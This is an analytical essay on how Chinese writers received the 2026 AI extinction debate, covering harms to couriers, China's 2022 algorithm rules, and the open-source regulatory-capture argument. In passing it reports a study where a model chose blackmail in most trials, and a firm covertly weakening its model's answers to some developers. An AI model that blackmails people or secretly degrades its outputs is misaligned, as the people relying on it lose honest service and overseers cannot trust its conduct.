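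Against the warnings, these articles quote American technology journalists, a blogger, a former Trump official and a scientist who has long opposed the doomers. They do not quote Gebru, Bender or Torres. Chinese readers in September 2026 therefore received the hype argument largely from people with no particular quarrel with the industry, and without the ethics researchers' account of whom it harms. The articles all date from 10 to 19 September, before OpenAI's second pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, so their writers did not have to explain why a firm advertising its power would withhold its newest model.

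Coxon's own views complicate the Chinese reading. He set off the affair with his warning, and he shares Hu's distrust of Amodei's policy on China, but he does so because he thinks the danger is too great for a race. *因"末日警告"走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), published by Phoenix's technology channel on 16 September, reports his answers to questions on X. He accused Anthropic's leaders of starting the latest race because they thought it inevitable, and of being so wary of both the Chinese and the American governments that "they do not believe negotiation is possible".

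## Which present harms Chinese writers have in mind

The Chinese reports of September 2026 passed on the hype argument but said little about whom AI harms. Chinese scholars, economists and regulators have said much more about that, though their lists of harms differ from the Western one.

Western critics take most of their standard examples from the United States: software that discriminates by race or sex, police use of AI, mass surveillance, underpaid contractors who label training data, and deepfakes. Four sources give a first look at how these examples are treated in China. Two are academic articles: Chen's, on Weber and AI governance, and *社会生产的自动化及其后果* ("The automation of social production and its consequences"), by Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026) of Nanjing University's School of Marxism. The third, Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025), collects doubts about AI from Chinese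 economists, engineers and officials for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. The fourth is the Chinese government's rules on recommendation algorithms, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

| Harm | Chen | Hu and Wang | Experts in Fu | Rules of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial and gender bias | One clause | Absent | Absent | Ban on biased user tags dropped from the draft |
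| State surveillance | Mainly American examples | In general terms | Absent | Outside their scope |
| Data labelling work | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Deepfakes | Manipulated opinion | Generated images in general | Fraud | Labels on synthetic content |
| Couriers and drivers | Yes | Absent | Absent | Article 20 |
| Price discrimination | One clause | Absent | Absent | Article 21 |
| Job loss | Central | Absent | Central | Absent |
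| Alienation | Central | Central | Absent | Partly, as addiction (Article 8) |
| Poorer countries | One report cited | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Deepfakes are the Western example that Chinese writers adopt most readily, though with different victims in mind. Western critics usually mention women whose faces appear in faked pornography. Fu quotes Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of a Chinese cybersecurity firm, who worries about scams. Chen worries about people who use fakes to sway public opinion.

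Even a shared word such as "discrimination" can refer to different victims. A Chinese legal text that CSIS, a Washington think tank, has translated lists four problems with algorithms: price discrimination, algorithmic discrimination, black boxes and collusion. The Chinese phrase for the first is 大数据杀熟 (*dashuju shashu*), roughly "using big data to fleece the regulars". A company learns from a loyal customer's purchases how much that customer will pay, and charges more. The victim can be any regular customer, not only someone who is poor or belongs to a minority.

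Four sources cannot represent all Chinese scholarship, and an empty cell in the table does not mean that nobody in China writes about the subject. Chinese law journals, for example, have discussed hidden discrimination in automated hiring since at least 2021. A proper count would need a systematic review of the ethical concerns in Chinese academic writing, like Zhu's *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (2022). That review came out six weeks before ChatGPT, so it would have to be repeated to cover the years of the extinction debate.

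### Chen Yun between utopia and doomsday

Chen, a political scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, submitted the article in June 2025, revised it in March 2026 and published it that year in *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报). It argues that a modern society must combine Weber's two kinds of rationality, one about ends and the other about means. Chen sees AI as the latest case in which reasoning about means has advanced further than reasoning about ends.

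Job loss is the main example. Chen compares it to an outdoor film show where people in the front rows stand up to see better, those behind them climb on benches, and soon nobody can watch properly. A firm that replaces its staff with software acts sensibly, but if every firm does it, the result is mass unemployment. Chen cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI would replace 300 million jobs worldwide. Chen also describes how Chinese online retailers brought in AI customer service from 2024 and dismissed much of the human staff, while shoppers who enjoyed the faster replies seldom realised that people had lost their jobs. Chen doubts that new occupations will absorb the losses as they did after the steam engine, because workers won't have time to retrain.

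Chen's account of exploitation relies on two Western economists, Yanis Varoufakis and Cédric Durand, and their idea of "technofeudalism". In Varoufakis's version, a platform such as Amazon now owns the market instead of competing in it, as a lord owned land, and takes a cut of everything sold there. Shops on the platform are its vassals. Couriers and warehouse staff, who do physical work under an algorithm's direction, are its proletariat, and everyone who posts or clicks without pay is a serf. Durand adds that a driver who leaves Uber for a rival only moves from one fief to another.

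This is explicit citation of Western critics of Silicon Valley, with references, and one of the two books is available in a mainland edition from Renmin University Press. But these writers criticize platform monopoly, not extinction warnings. Chen's thirteen references include Weber, Kant, Yuval Noah Harari, Henry Ford and the science fiction writer Liu Cixin, but none of the AI ethics researchers who objected to the pause letter. Chen uses Marx's concept of alienation without listing him in the references.

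Racial and gender bias appears only in a clause about hiring and credit scores, in one of seven groups of technical risk. State surveillance appears mostly through American events. Chen praises California for restricting facial recognition, and describes how Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Pentagon. Chen makes one cautious criticism that could apply to China, writing that rolling out digital governance on a large scale is a cause for concern where privacy is poorly protected, and that nobody should impose it on everyone just to cut costs. The problems Chen then describes are real, but much milder than what police can do with the same data. Old people struggle with apps, and foreigners in China cannot use them without a Chinese phone number or bank card.

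Chen wants to get beyond stories of doomsday but takes the danger of extinction seriously, writing that a dismissive attitude to doomsday talk is more frightening than the talk itself. Chen sides with those who want to align superintelligence first, and calls them the humanists, against the "effective accelerationists", who want AI developed at full speed even if it replaces us. A footnote cites the pause letter, with apparent approval, as an example of scientists and citizens asking for regulation.

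Two of Chen's arguments for alarm are weak. The first concerns the Club of Rome, which warned in 1972 that exponential growth would bring collapse in the first half of this century. Chen says people prevented the collapse by listening. But that period has twenty-four years left, and a warning that counts as right whether or not the disaster comes cannot be tested. The second concerns Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages that humans may only read. It launched in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million registered agents within days. Chen quotes agents that complain about their masters and takes this as a sign of an emerging self. But the agents learned to write from human forums, so their complaints are little evidence of one.

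Chen most fears a small elite that uses biotechnology and AI to raise itself above everyone else, an idea from Harari's *Homo Deus*. Chen's remedies are education, daily reading away from screens, a global regulator for AI and a four-article "humanist manifesto". The manifesto calls for AI to stay silent in moments of art, solitude and mourning, and for cities to keep some inefficient public spaces. None of its articles is about pay or working hours. Chen includes couriers among those harmed, but the remedies hardly address them and suit an educated person with time to read.

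### Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun on the automated society

Hu and Wang begin their explanation further back, with Marx. In their account, machines first took over the factory, where workers became organs of a mechanical system. By the mid-twentieth century, technology had reshaped all of society, as the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse described. The present stage is "cyber society", in which AI automates the production of meaning as well as goods. Hu and Wang take only the phrase "iron cage" from Weber. Most of the article's other sources are European philosophers, including Foucault, Heidegger, Jean Baudrillard and Paul Virilio.

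Hu and Wang describe harms to relationships. Universities approve absences by screenshot, so nobody has to ask why a student is away. Online shopping removes the chance encounters that used to come with buying things. Coupons and daily check-ins require customers to report to a given shop at a given time. Hu and Wang mock the shops by comparing this to *shuanggui* (双规), the Communist Party's practice of summoning members under investigation to a set place at a set time.

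They are more direct about surveillance than Chen. They cite *Our Biometric Future*, a book about facial recognition by the American scholar Kelly Gates, which is the closest their notes come to Western AI ethics. They write that cameras, satellites and phones already form a seamless network that a single power could operate, and that governments and large companies can still monopolise data. But they consider a liberal critique of state power much too simple, because the network is open and anyone can use it to watch anyone else. Their examples are strangers who expose people's identities online, bystanders who film an accident instead of helping, and an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which an online vote decides who dies. They conclude that totalitarian power is now within everybody's reach.

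Hu and Wang adapt the "viewer society" of the Norwegian criminologist Thomas Mathiesen, who held that the few were watching the many more closely while the many also watched the few. They report both parts of his claim, but nearly all their worked examples concern ordinary people watching one another. They tell readers that the state can see everyone, then ask them to worry about internet mobs.

The article does not discuss extinction. Hu and Wang mention in passing James Lovelock's idea of an age that robots dominate, and they explain that Ellul did not mean technology would evolve on its own as in dystopian films. They close by saying that the problem is whether civilisation survives, not an ethical question about controlling technology, but they mean the loss of a human way of life, not of human lives. They propose changing the mode of production and imagining a modernity unlike the Western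 one, which they connect to Chinese-style modernisation, the party's own phrase. Yet many of their examples of what has gone wrong are Chinese, such as WeChat, the shopping sites Taobao and JD, and the bicycle-sharing firm Mobike, which suggests that China already has the modernity they attribute to the West.

### Couriers, drivers and the algorithm that sends them out

Hu and Wang leave out the harm that best fits the Western pattern, which is the control of delivery couriers by algorithms. An app decides which courier gets an order, by what route and in how many minutes, and a courier who disagrees has nobody to argue with. Carnegie Endowment (2024) research traces how the issue reached Chinese policymakers through a magazine article that described how delivery algorithms exploited couriers and put them in danger. The article went viral in 2020, two and a half years before the pause letter.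 A Chinese author could therefore raise couriers in an argument about AI without getting the idea from Gebru or Bender, so the example is poor evidence of borrowing.

Chinese research on platform work also has its own theory, drawn from Marx. Liu Yong, Zhang Ruiqi and Zhou Shaodong (2026), who work in schools of Marxism in Wuhan, interviewed ride-hailing and taxi drivers in four cities about 养号 (*yanghao*), "nursing the account". Drivers believe the app favours accounts with a good record, so they keep accepting trips to protect their standing even when the extra work hardly pays. Liu and colleagues analyse this using Marx's account of piece wages, in which a worker paid by the job drives himself harder than a foreman could. The platform also keeps the data and experience that drivers accumulate. Like Western ethics researchers, Liu and colleagues want the algorithm's "black box" opened,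 but they call on the state to do it and base their argument on *Capital*.

### What the 2022 rules cover

*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) connects the couriers' cause to the rules on recommendation algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration adopted the rules on 16 November 2021, and four government departments issued them in an order dated 31 December. They took effect on 1 March 2022, more than a year before the extinction statement. They are the clearest example of the kind of regulation that an argument from present harms supports in China.

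The rules include several measures that Western critics ask for. Companies must tell users that an algorithm is choosing for them and explain its basic principles (Article 16). They must let users switch it off (Article 17). They may not build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending (Article 8). Platforms that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that set orders, pay, hours, rewards and penalties (Article 20). The word "penalties" appears in the official Chinese text but not in the English version. Companies also may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits (Article 21).

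The government dropped a protection against bias, a Western concern, from the final version of the rules that couriers inspired. According to DigiChina, the draft barred companies from using "discriminatory or biased user tags", while the final Article 10 bars only tags based on unlawful or harmful information. The government's 2023 rules on generative AI do require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief and sex, among other grounds.

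The penalties are also uneven. A company that breaks the article on addiction and refuses to correct itself faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform. Articles 20 and 21, which cover couriers and customers, carry no fine and refer the authorities to other laws. This matters less for overcharged customers, because the Personal Information Protection Law of August 2021 also regulates automated decisions. Couriers are worse off, because platforms mostly do not employ them directly and much of labour law applies only to people with an employer.

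The same rules also give the state more control over speech. Companies must "uphold mainstream value orientations" (Article 6) and put content that fits those values on front pages and lists of trending searches (Article 11). Article 14 forbids them to use algorithms to influence public opinion. Together, these articles forbid companies to manipulate what people read for their own ends but require them to do so for the state's. Companies must register algorithms that can sway opinion or mobilise people, but they would not have to register a dispatch system merely because it exhausts couriers. JURIST's *China creates new rules to control algorithm recommendation services* (2022) warned that the rules could tighten control of free speech online. The Chinese press reported this side of the rules openly. The headline in *Qilu Evening News* (齐鲁晚报), a Shandong paper, was about the ban on influencing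 opinion, and its report put "ideological security" before social fairness among the things that bad algorithms threaten.

A Chinese author who says that regulators should attend to present harms is asking for protection that people need, but is also supporting an office that censors. Western critics who want an agency to police algorithms seldom have to consider this, because the agency they have in mind would not also censor.

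Four years later the government was still working on the couriers' problem. Guidelines that the party and the State Council published in April 2026 call for reasonable pay, and for workers to have the right to know about, take part in and choose the rules of the algorithms that direct them. Xinhua's *China strengthens protection of rights, interests in new occupations* (2026) puts the number of such workers at 84 million. The guidelines also call for an effort to "guide" these workers towards reasonable expectations about income. The Star's *China formalises labour rules for gig workers on online platforms* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that platforms must submit their algorithms for review, and that the government aims to standardise labour practices broadly by 2027. Officials in Shanghai have already brought platforms into formal talks about their algorithms. Ge Tianren and Dai Chen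 (2026) study these talks as a form of "algorithmic democracy".

Couriers do not always welcome limits on their hours. In 2025 Meituan, the largest delivery platform, began to log couriers off after twelve hours of deliveries. In May 2026 *Workers' Daily* (工人日报) interviewed Wan Denghui, a courier whom the app had forced offline more than 200 times in a little over a year. He said that he was less tired, and that he had worked such hours because he needed the money. Other couriers and experts told the paper that the measure prevents the worst accidents, but they wanted it to be more flexible. A limit on hours reduces exhaustion but does not change the rate per delivery that causes it.

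### The charge of selective use

A critic could object that the Chinese list of harms keeps to what is safe to publish. The Western researchers who denounce Silicon Valley also denounce state surveillance, whichever state is responsible. An author in China who borrows only their criticism of Silicon Valley leaves out a central part of their case. Those researchers are mainly concerned with what powerful organisations do to people who cannot answer back, and in China the most powerful organisation is the state. MERICS, a research institute in Berlin, finds the gap between ethical principles and practice especially wide in China, because the Communist Party sees AI as a core means of realising its vision of government.

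This objection fits Chen, and Hu and Wang, better as a complaint about balance than as a charge that they misuse the Western ethics researchers, whom they do not use. Chen discusses surveillance in California and Washington, and Hu and Wang stop discussing the state just when the argument becomes specific. Censorship is an obvious explanation for both choices, but neither article contains evidence of the reasons for them.

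Replacing Western examples of harm with Chinese ones is legitimate in itself, because the Western examples are local too. Race is prominent in them because American courts, landlords and police have a history of racial discrimination, which software learns from their records. A writer in Shanghai who repeated these examples and ignored China's 84 million platform workers would be letting foreigners decide which harms matter, and Western ethics researchers would themselves object to that. The courier's case also has the same structure as the Western ones, in which a powerful organisation uses opaque software on a person who cannot appeal.

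But this defence covers only the Western examples that writers have replaced with Chinese ones. Nobody has replaced the example of police cameras, because Chinese police use them too. The 2022 rules have the same gap, since they apply to companies that provide internet information services and not to a public security bureau that matches faces in a crowd.

Comparing the two countries' records can also become a way to evade criticism. Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak write that debates about which state's harms are "worse" often end in "whataboutery", which distracts from the seriousness of both. Their essay was for the AI Now Institute, an American research group and one of the main Western critics of the technology companies. They want critics to hold Chinese and American actors to account alike, but they mainly criticize the American side. People in Washington, they say, present any check on American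 companies as a gift to Chinese authoritarianism, and so use China's surveillance as an excuse for leaving Silicon Valley alone. A Chinese commentator who answers a question about cameras in Xinjiang with one about American police is evading criticism in the same way.

Whittaker and colleagues also point out that such comparisons erase the people in China who resist. They cite delivery and other gig workers who speak out about their conditions, and a "thriving public dialogue" about facial recognition in public spaces and housing compounds. This usefully corrects the idea that Chinese authors can say nothing about surveillance, though the essay gives no examples and "thriving" is probably generous. Criticising a property manager who scans residents' faces at the gate is much less dangerous than criticising the police who can ask for the scans.

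### When unequal exposure is the existential risk

Some critics reject the contrast between present harms and existential risk because they think AI already threatens the existence of some populations. Singh and Vale argue this in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, another AI Now publication. They start from a point in risk research, that a danger depends on the hazard and on how exposed and vulnerable people are. An earthquake that damages a rich city can destroy a poor one. Singh and Vale argue that scholars who think only about superintelligence study the hazard and neglect exposure and vulnerability.

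Singh and Vale then describe three dangers. Armies of rich countries use partly autonomous weapons mainly on people in poor ones, and a UN panel reported that such weapons had been deployed in Libya against retreating forces. Automation may end the outsourcing on which economies like the Philippines depend, where chatbots already threaten call centres and there may be no safety net. And poor countries supply the minerals for AI and receive its electronic waste. They call these risks equal in "magnitude and moral significance" to those in the extinction debate. They also argue against Nick Bostrom using one of his own categories of existential catastrophe, "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismal and irreparable form. They think that avoiding a rogue superintelligence by accepting ecological collapse and mass misery in the South should count as such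 a catastrophe.

The point about vulnerability is right and would improve most writing on extinction. The claim of equal magnitude is much harder to accept. Drone strikes and lost call-centre jobs are grave, but they do not end humanity's future, or even a country's, and part of the economic case was a forecast. The argument depends on a wider definition of "existential" than safety researchers use, and someone who keeps the narrow definition can accept every fact in the essay and still think extinction is worse. Singh and Vale also make the distraction argument explicitly, saying that a largely Northern agenda decides which problems get limited research money.

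Singh and Vale do not mention China. Chen's article comes close to their economic argument when it cites an International Labour Organization report, which found that AI will hit less developed countries harder and widen their gap with rich ones. But the more familiar Chinese complaint, which Dong attributes to China's official position, is that a few nations should not monopolise a global public good. On that view, poor countries suffer because they have too little AI. Singh and Vale describe harms that more access would not fix, such as drones and lost call centres, because they come from other people using AI on those countries.

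It is also awkward for China to promote Singh and Vale's version of the argument, because Chinese firms sell technology in the countries the two write about. AI Now's series on China opened with an essay by Alexandria Williams, a journalist who worked for a Chinese technology company before she went to Kenya to report on Chinese technology in Africa. A Chinese author who adopted Singh and Vale's argument in full would have to apply it to Chinese firms as well as American ones.

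## The open-source capture argument, joined to the harms argument or kept apart

Critics who want AI companies held responsible for exhausted couriers, lost call-centre jobs and faked pornography are asking for more rules, but some of the best-known people who dismiss extinction warnings want fewer, at least for those who build models. They fear that the warnings will lead to rules only the largest firms can meet, and that these rules will eliminate "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. People often call such models open source, though few of their developers also publish the training data. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

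### The argument in steps

The capture argument appeared in print within a day of the extinction statement. Writing in The Conversation, a researcher on general AI noted that almost everything behind ChatGPT was published research, so free alternatives would soon flood the market. A memo apparently leaked from Google had already said that the company had "no moat", meaning nothing to keep rivals out. Sam Altman had suggested that the US government license the developers it trusted to train AI. Emad Mostaque, who ran the open-model company Stability AI, said that licences "are a kinda moat".

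Andrew Ng gave the argument its best-known form that October. Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team, taught Altman at Stanford, and from 2014 to 2017 was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, so he is well known in China. In an interview that Business Insider relayed, he said that some large companies would "rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore spreading fear of extinction. He called that fear a weapon for lobbyists and warned that licensing could crush innovation. With his later letters, the argument runs:

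1. Human extinction from AI is unrealistic.
2. Open models compete with the closed products of a few large firms.
3. Fear of extinction persuades governments to put duties on whoever trains or releases a model, such as licences, or liability for what strangers later do with it.
4. Large firms can meet those duties, and small or open developers often cannot.
5. The warnings therefore shield large firms from competition, and governments should restrict harmful uses of AI, not the building of models.

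Many versions add that the firms spread the fear for this purpose. Ng said so in 2023 but was more careful in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024). There he lists incentives for doomsaying, including burdens on open-weight rivals, attention, and sales of compliance services, but says that any one person's motives are hard to guess. He prefers to argue about what a policy would do. The five steps don't depend on that motive, because a sincere warning can also lead to a law that suits the biggest firms.

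Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture, and said their success would leave a few companies in control of AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). In The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he says that firms that trust only themselves to build AI safely have a "superiority complex". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports his later response to Anthropic's account of a cyberattack that AI had carried out almost unaided. He said that such companies used questionable studies to shut out open-source competitors. In a talk that CFA Institute (2026) summarised, he proposed regulating the deployment of AI but not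 its research and development.

LeCun made the case for open-source AI to the United Nations in 2026 without accusing anyone. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) includes the transcript. LeCun calls the dangers "very widely overstated" and compares limits on access to fifteenth-century limits on printing. He argues that if a handful of American and Chinese companies supply every assistant, their biases will filter what everyone reads. Belshaw introduces the speech by saying that the fears are being overblown, "probably" to ensure that regulation destroys open alternatives, but LeCun makes no such claim about motive in the speech.

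Both men have a stake in open-source AI. Meta built its AI strategy on open models while LeCun worked there, and he now promotes an international project to train a shared model. Ng says he is "strongly pro open source". These interests don't refute their arguments, just as owning shares doesn't refute Evan Hubinger's.

Supporters sometimes overstate the fourth step. In TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, Ala Shaabana, who co-founded a foundation for open AI, said that Biden's executive order would make developers get government approval for their training. The order required only reports, and only from developers of the very largest models.

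The third step is also less dependable than it looks, as one of Ng's own examples shows. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), Ng complains that Anthropic barred developers from using its model Claude Fable 5 to build competing language models, and at first did so by secretly weakening the answers they got. Anthropic said it was unsafe for others to advance AI in this way. That is good evidence of a firm using safety to hinder competitors. But Ng then describes how the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use the model, even inside the United States, after which Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Ng remarks that a company that markets its product through fear makes the government more likely to believe it. In this case, the fear led to a rule that made Anthropic lose its own customers.

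### Where it parts from the distraction argument

| | Distraction argument | Open-source capture argument |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the warnings | They take attention from harm that AI already does | They lead to rules that keep competitors out |
| Who is hurt | People whom AI misjudges, watches, fakes or underpays | Open developers, small firms and users left with few suppliers |
| What the state should do | Make companies disclose their data and answer for their products | Restrict harmful uses and leave model-building alone |
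| How to treat open models | No common position | Protect them from licences and from liability for misuse |

People who make either argument think that talk of extinction helps the leading companies, and they dislike the concentration of power in a few of them, so one person can hold both. The four computer scientists who wrote in *Noema* held both in 2023, when they warned that limits on open models could help a monopoly. LeCun apparently did too. Tech Newsday paraphrases him as saying that a focus on superintelligence diverts attention from worker exploitation and data theft, but the reporter may have supplied those examples, since they are the first two harms on DAIR's list of the previous March.

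The two arguments conflict over regulation. On the ethics side, the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* objects to an "aggressive narrative attack on AI regulation as anti-innovation". Ng writes that no regulation is often better than too much.

Ng is also suspicious of messages about present harms. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng 2026) describes a British study of which messages turn people against AI. Extinction mostly failed, while war, the environment, lost jobs and harm to children worked better, so Ng expects a flood of messages about those. He says each topic deserves serious attention, but he considers fears about data centres and jobs overblown and calls one-sided use of these topics propaganda. Unlike Hanna and Bender, who treat extinction as an invented problem and the others as real, Ng asks who gains from both kinds of alarm.

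### LeCun and Gebru in 2020

LeCun and Timnit Gebru had quarrelled in public three years before either argument became famous. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. Someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man. LeCun wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) reports that Gebru replied that she was sick of this framing and that one cannot reduce the harms of machine learning to biased data.

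LeCun and his critics were closer on the technical question than their quarrel suggests. The Gradient (2020) reproduces the thread in which LeCun listed five causes of bias: the data, the hand-designed features, the model's architecture, its objective, and its deployment. He still thought data was the main cause in modern systems. Others answered that the objective matters more than he allowed, since a system trained to minimise its average error will drift towards the majority's faces.

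Their larger disagreement was about who is responsible. LeCun wrote that bias has far worse consequences in a deployed product than in an academic paper, so engineers who deploy a system should take more care than researchers who invent it. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, objected that this frees the designer from thinking about hidden assumptions. Gebru had just argued in a tutorial, quoted in VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, that "fairness is about society as well" and that engineers can't shy away from it. LeCun told her that he admired her work and was sorry his way of communicating had become the story. She did not accept this as an apology for what he had done, and he left Twitter.

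This is good evidence that LeCun and Gebru do not belong to one camp, although the dispute was about bias, and they mostly agree about extinction. Their later split over rules was already visible in it. By 2026, LeCun's view that responsibility begins at deployment had become a demand that regulators ignore research, while Gebru thinks that much of the harm begins there. A Chinese writer who quotes them side by side against Silicon Valley would have to leave out this disagreement. Any writer who wanted to could have found it, since Synced is the English edition of the Beijing technology outlet Jiqizhixin (机器之心).

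### A licence to train

In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and calls it regulatory capture. Such a system might require a licence to train any model above a certain amount of computing power. Applicants would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities and keep control of the finished model.

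The usual objection is that the paperwork costs small developers proportionally more. A hypothetical cost of five million dollars would add 5% to a training run of 100 million dollars and 250% to a run of two million. But a threshold set high enough would exempt the smaller developer, and the open-weight rivals that most worry the closed laboratories, such as Meta and Alibaba, are large enough to pay.

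Developers who release model weights could not meet the condition about control. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that once a developer has released the weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. A licence that requires those powers forbids open release by any developer, rich or poor, so an exemption for small firms would not help. The capture argument is much stronger against this condition than against the fees, though Ng and others more often mention compliance costs.

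In a letter printed in the newsletter issue *Qwen3.7 Max Challenges Google for Third Place* (2026), Ng compares over-regulated AI with hair braiding, for which many American states require hundreds of hours of training. The comparison fits badly with the rest of the letter. Ng says that Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, has created a legitimate risk while defenders catch up, and he approves of an order under which laboratories voluntarily share their models with the government. So he accepts some government interest in models, and his objection to licensing is partly a disagreement about how much danger there is.

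A critic on the ethics side would also reject this licence, because a company could pass every test for dangerous abilities without disclosing its training data, paying its labellers properly or compensating anyone for a wrongful arrest. But this critic would change the licence's conditions rather than abolish it. If the agency required disclosure and liability instead, it would address the ethics critic's complaint but strengthen Ng's. The two groups could testify against the same bill, but they would disagree about what to pass in its place.

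### An open model and faked sexual images

Suppose instead that a company releases the weights of an image model, and a man retrains it at home on photographs of a colleague to make sexual pictures of her. Hanna and Bender's essay in Scientific American counts deepfake pornography among the dangers that already exist, so this case is central for them. It is also consistent with Ng's position, since he supports limits on applications that harm people. Both sides would punish the man and close a website that sold the service, without needing an opinion on extinction.

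The open-source argument and the harms argument disagree about what the company that trains a model should be liable for. Ng calls it unreasonable to make trainers liable when others misuse their models, and an analyst interviewed by TechNewsWorld expects such liability to frighten contributors away from open projects. Ethics critics want companies to answer for what their products put out. For a closed chatbot, these positions can lead to similar laws, because the company that trains the model also runs the service, so a rule on deployment covers it. With open weights, a user at home deploys the model, and a regulator who may act only against deployment has nobody to act against before that user harms someone.

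The company could have kept pornography out of the training data before release, but it can't withdraw the model afterwards. Amodei makes this point about open weights, and here it applies to a harm that nobody considers speculative. A critic who puts the victim first therefore has to accept part of the closed laboratories' argument. Defenders of open models can reply that people abuse closed services too, and that a ban on open release would also stop outside researchers from examining models for bias.

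A narrower rule might satisfy some people on both sides. It would hold developers liable for what they could have prevented before release, such as training on stolen intimate images, but not for everything users do later. Ng might still find it too strict, and some victims' advocates might find it too weak.

### Four patterns in Chinese texts

Chinese writers can make the harms argument alone, the capture argument alone, or join the two. Those who join them can target American companies or the American government's attempt to contain China. The texts below come mostly from the business and technology press of September 2026 and include no mainland journal article on open models, so if none of them fits one of these patterns, that is only weak evidence that nobody writes that way.

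Yunfeng Zhang's 2023 EqualOcean article is the best example of the harms argument made alone, though it is in English. Zhang asks for openness about data and training, but not for the release of model weights. Liu Yong and colleagues, in their study of drivers who nurse their accounts, argue from piece wages and do not use the dispute over extinction. A writer who leaves that dispute out can propose something a Chinese ministry could do right away, and can avoid the question of whether superintelligence is possible. But such a text gives no reason to distrust the extinction warnings, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to criticise them, since bad dispatch algorithms and a real danger of extinction can exist together.

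The fullest example of the capture argument made without the harms argument is *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety"), which the business site Huxiu (虎嗅) republished from a WeChat account on 15 September 2026. The writer, who signs as Sleepy, argues that paid stories about AI create public anxiety, which is then turned into regulatory power and higher valuations. The article begins with the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who said that a lobbying firm had offered her money and a finished script to warn that AI will destroy humanity. She turned the offer down.

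Sleepy's best evidence concerns Anthropic. The company announced that frontier AI had crossed a dangerous threshold, and on the same page sold twelve institutions access to its new model at 125 dollars per million output tokens, the units of text used for billing. Another Anthropic result, that a model chose blackmail in 96% of trials, held only when researchers had closed off every legitimate alternative, a condition the headlines left out. Sleepy is also fair enough to report that opponents of regulation pay 5,000 dollars for an optimistic video and have more than 140 million dollars in political money behind them.

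Yet the article fits poorly with the harms argument, because one of its examples of manufactured feeling is an eight-million-dollar advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute in which mothers describe their children's suicides. The campaign also counts against the distraction argument, because the institute, which published the pause letter, is spending money to draw attention to a present harm. Sleepy describes capture in general, and Huxiu's summary of the article does not mention open models.

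爱范儿 (ifanr) also relays Kevin Bass's accusation against Anthropic, though Bass is not an ethics researcher. The plainest Chinese version of the open-source charge comes from Taiwan's *United Daily News*. Its report *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？* summarises a *Guardian* article, including a former Hugging Face engineer's claim that Amodei wants to slow AI to hold down cheap Chinese open models. It also quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, who says that claims about extinction are unscientific because they can be neither falsified nor verified. The two accusations appear a few paragraphs apart, and the newspaper endorses neither. It also includes Yoshua Bengio's reply that slowing down is against the interest of companies about to sell shares.

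A writer who makes only the capture argument can name a culprit and a motive without saying whom AI harms. But the argument contains no proposed rules and nothing that would help people harmed by Chinese platforms.

The search found no Chinese text that states both arguments in full. The nearest is Zhou (2026), *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, published in English in the newsletter China Tech Bite on 5 October. Zhou argues that AI companies, chipmakers and lobbyists all manufacture "risk narratives" and compete to define "danger", while the public is absent from negotiations over its own fate. The introduction ends by asking whom AI serves and who should hold it accountable, as AI ethics critics also do. But the introduction names no injured group and does not mention open models, so it joins a complaint about lobbying to a general concern for the public.

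A writer who fully joined the two arguments could make a powerful case that the same companies exploit less powerful people, exclude competitors, and use talk of extinction to excuse both. The writer would also have to say what the state should do, and the two arguments lead to different answers. The sexual-image example is the hardest case, since a rule that protects the victim may burden the open-source developer. The writer would need something like duties that grow with a company's revenue, or the narrow liability described above. A mainland writer would also have to explain why Tencent and Alibaba are not incumbents in the same sense.

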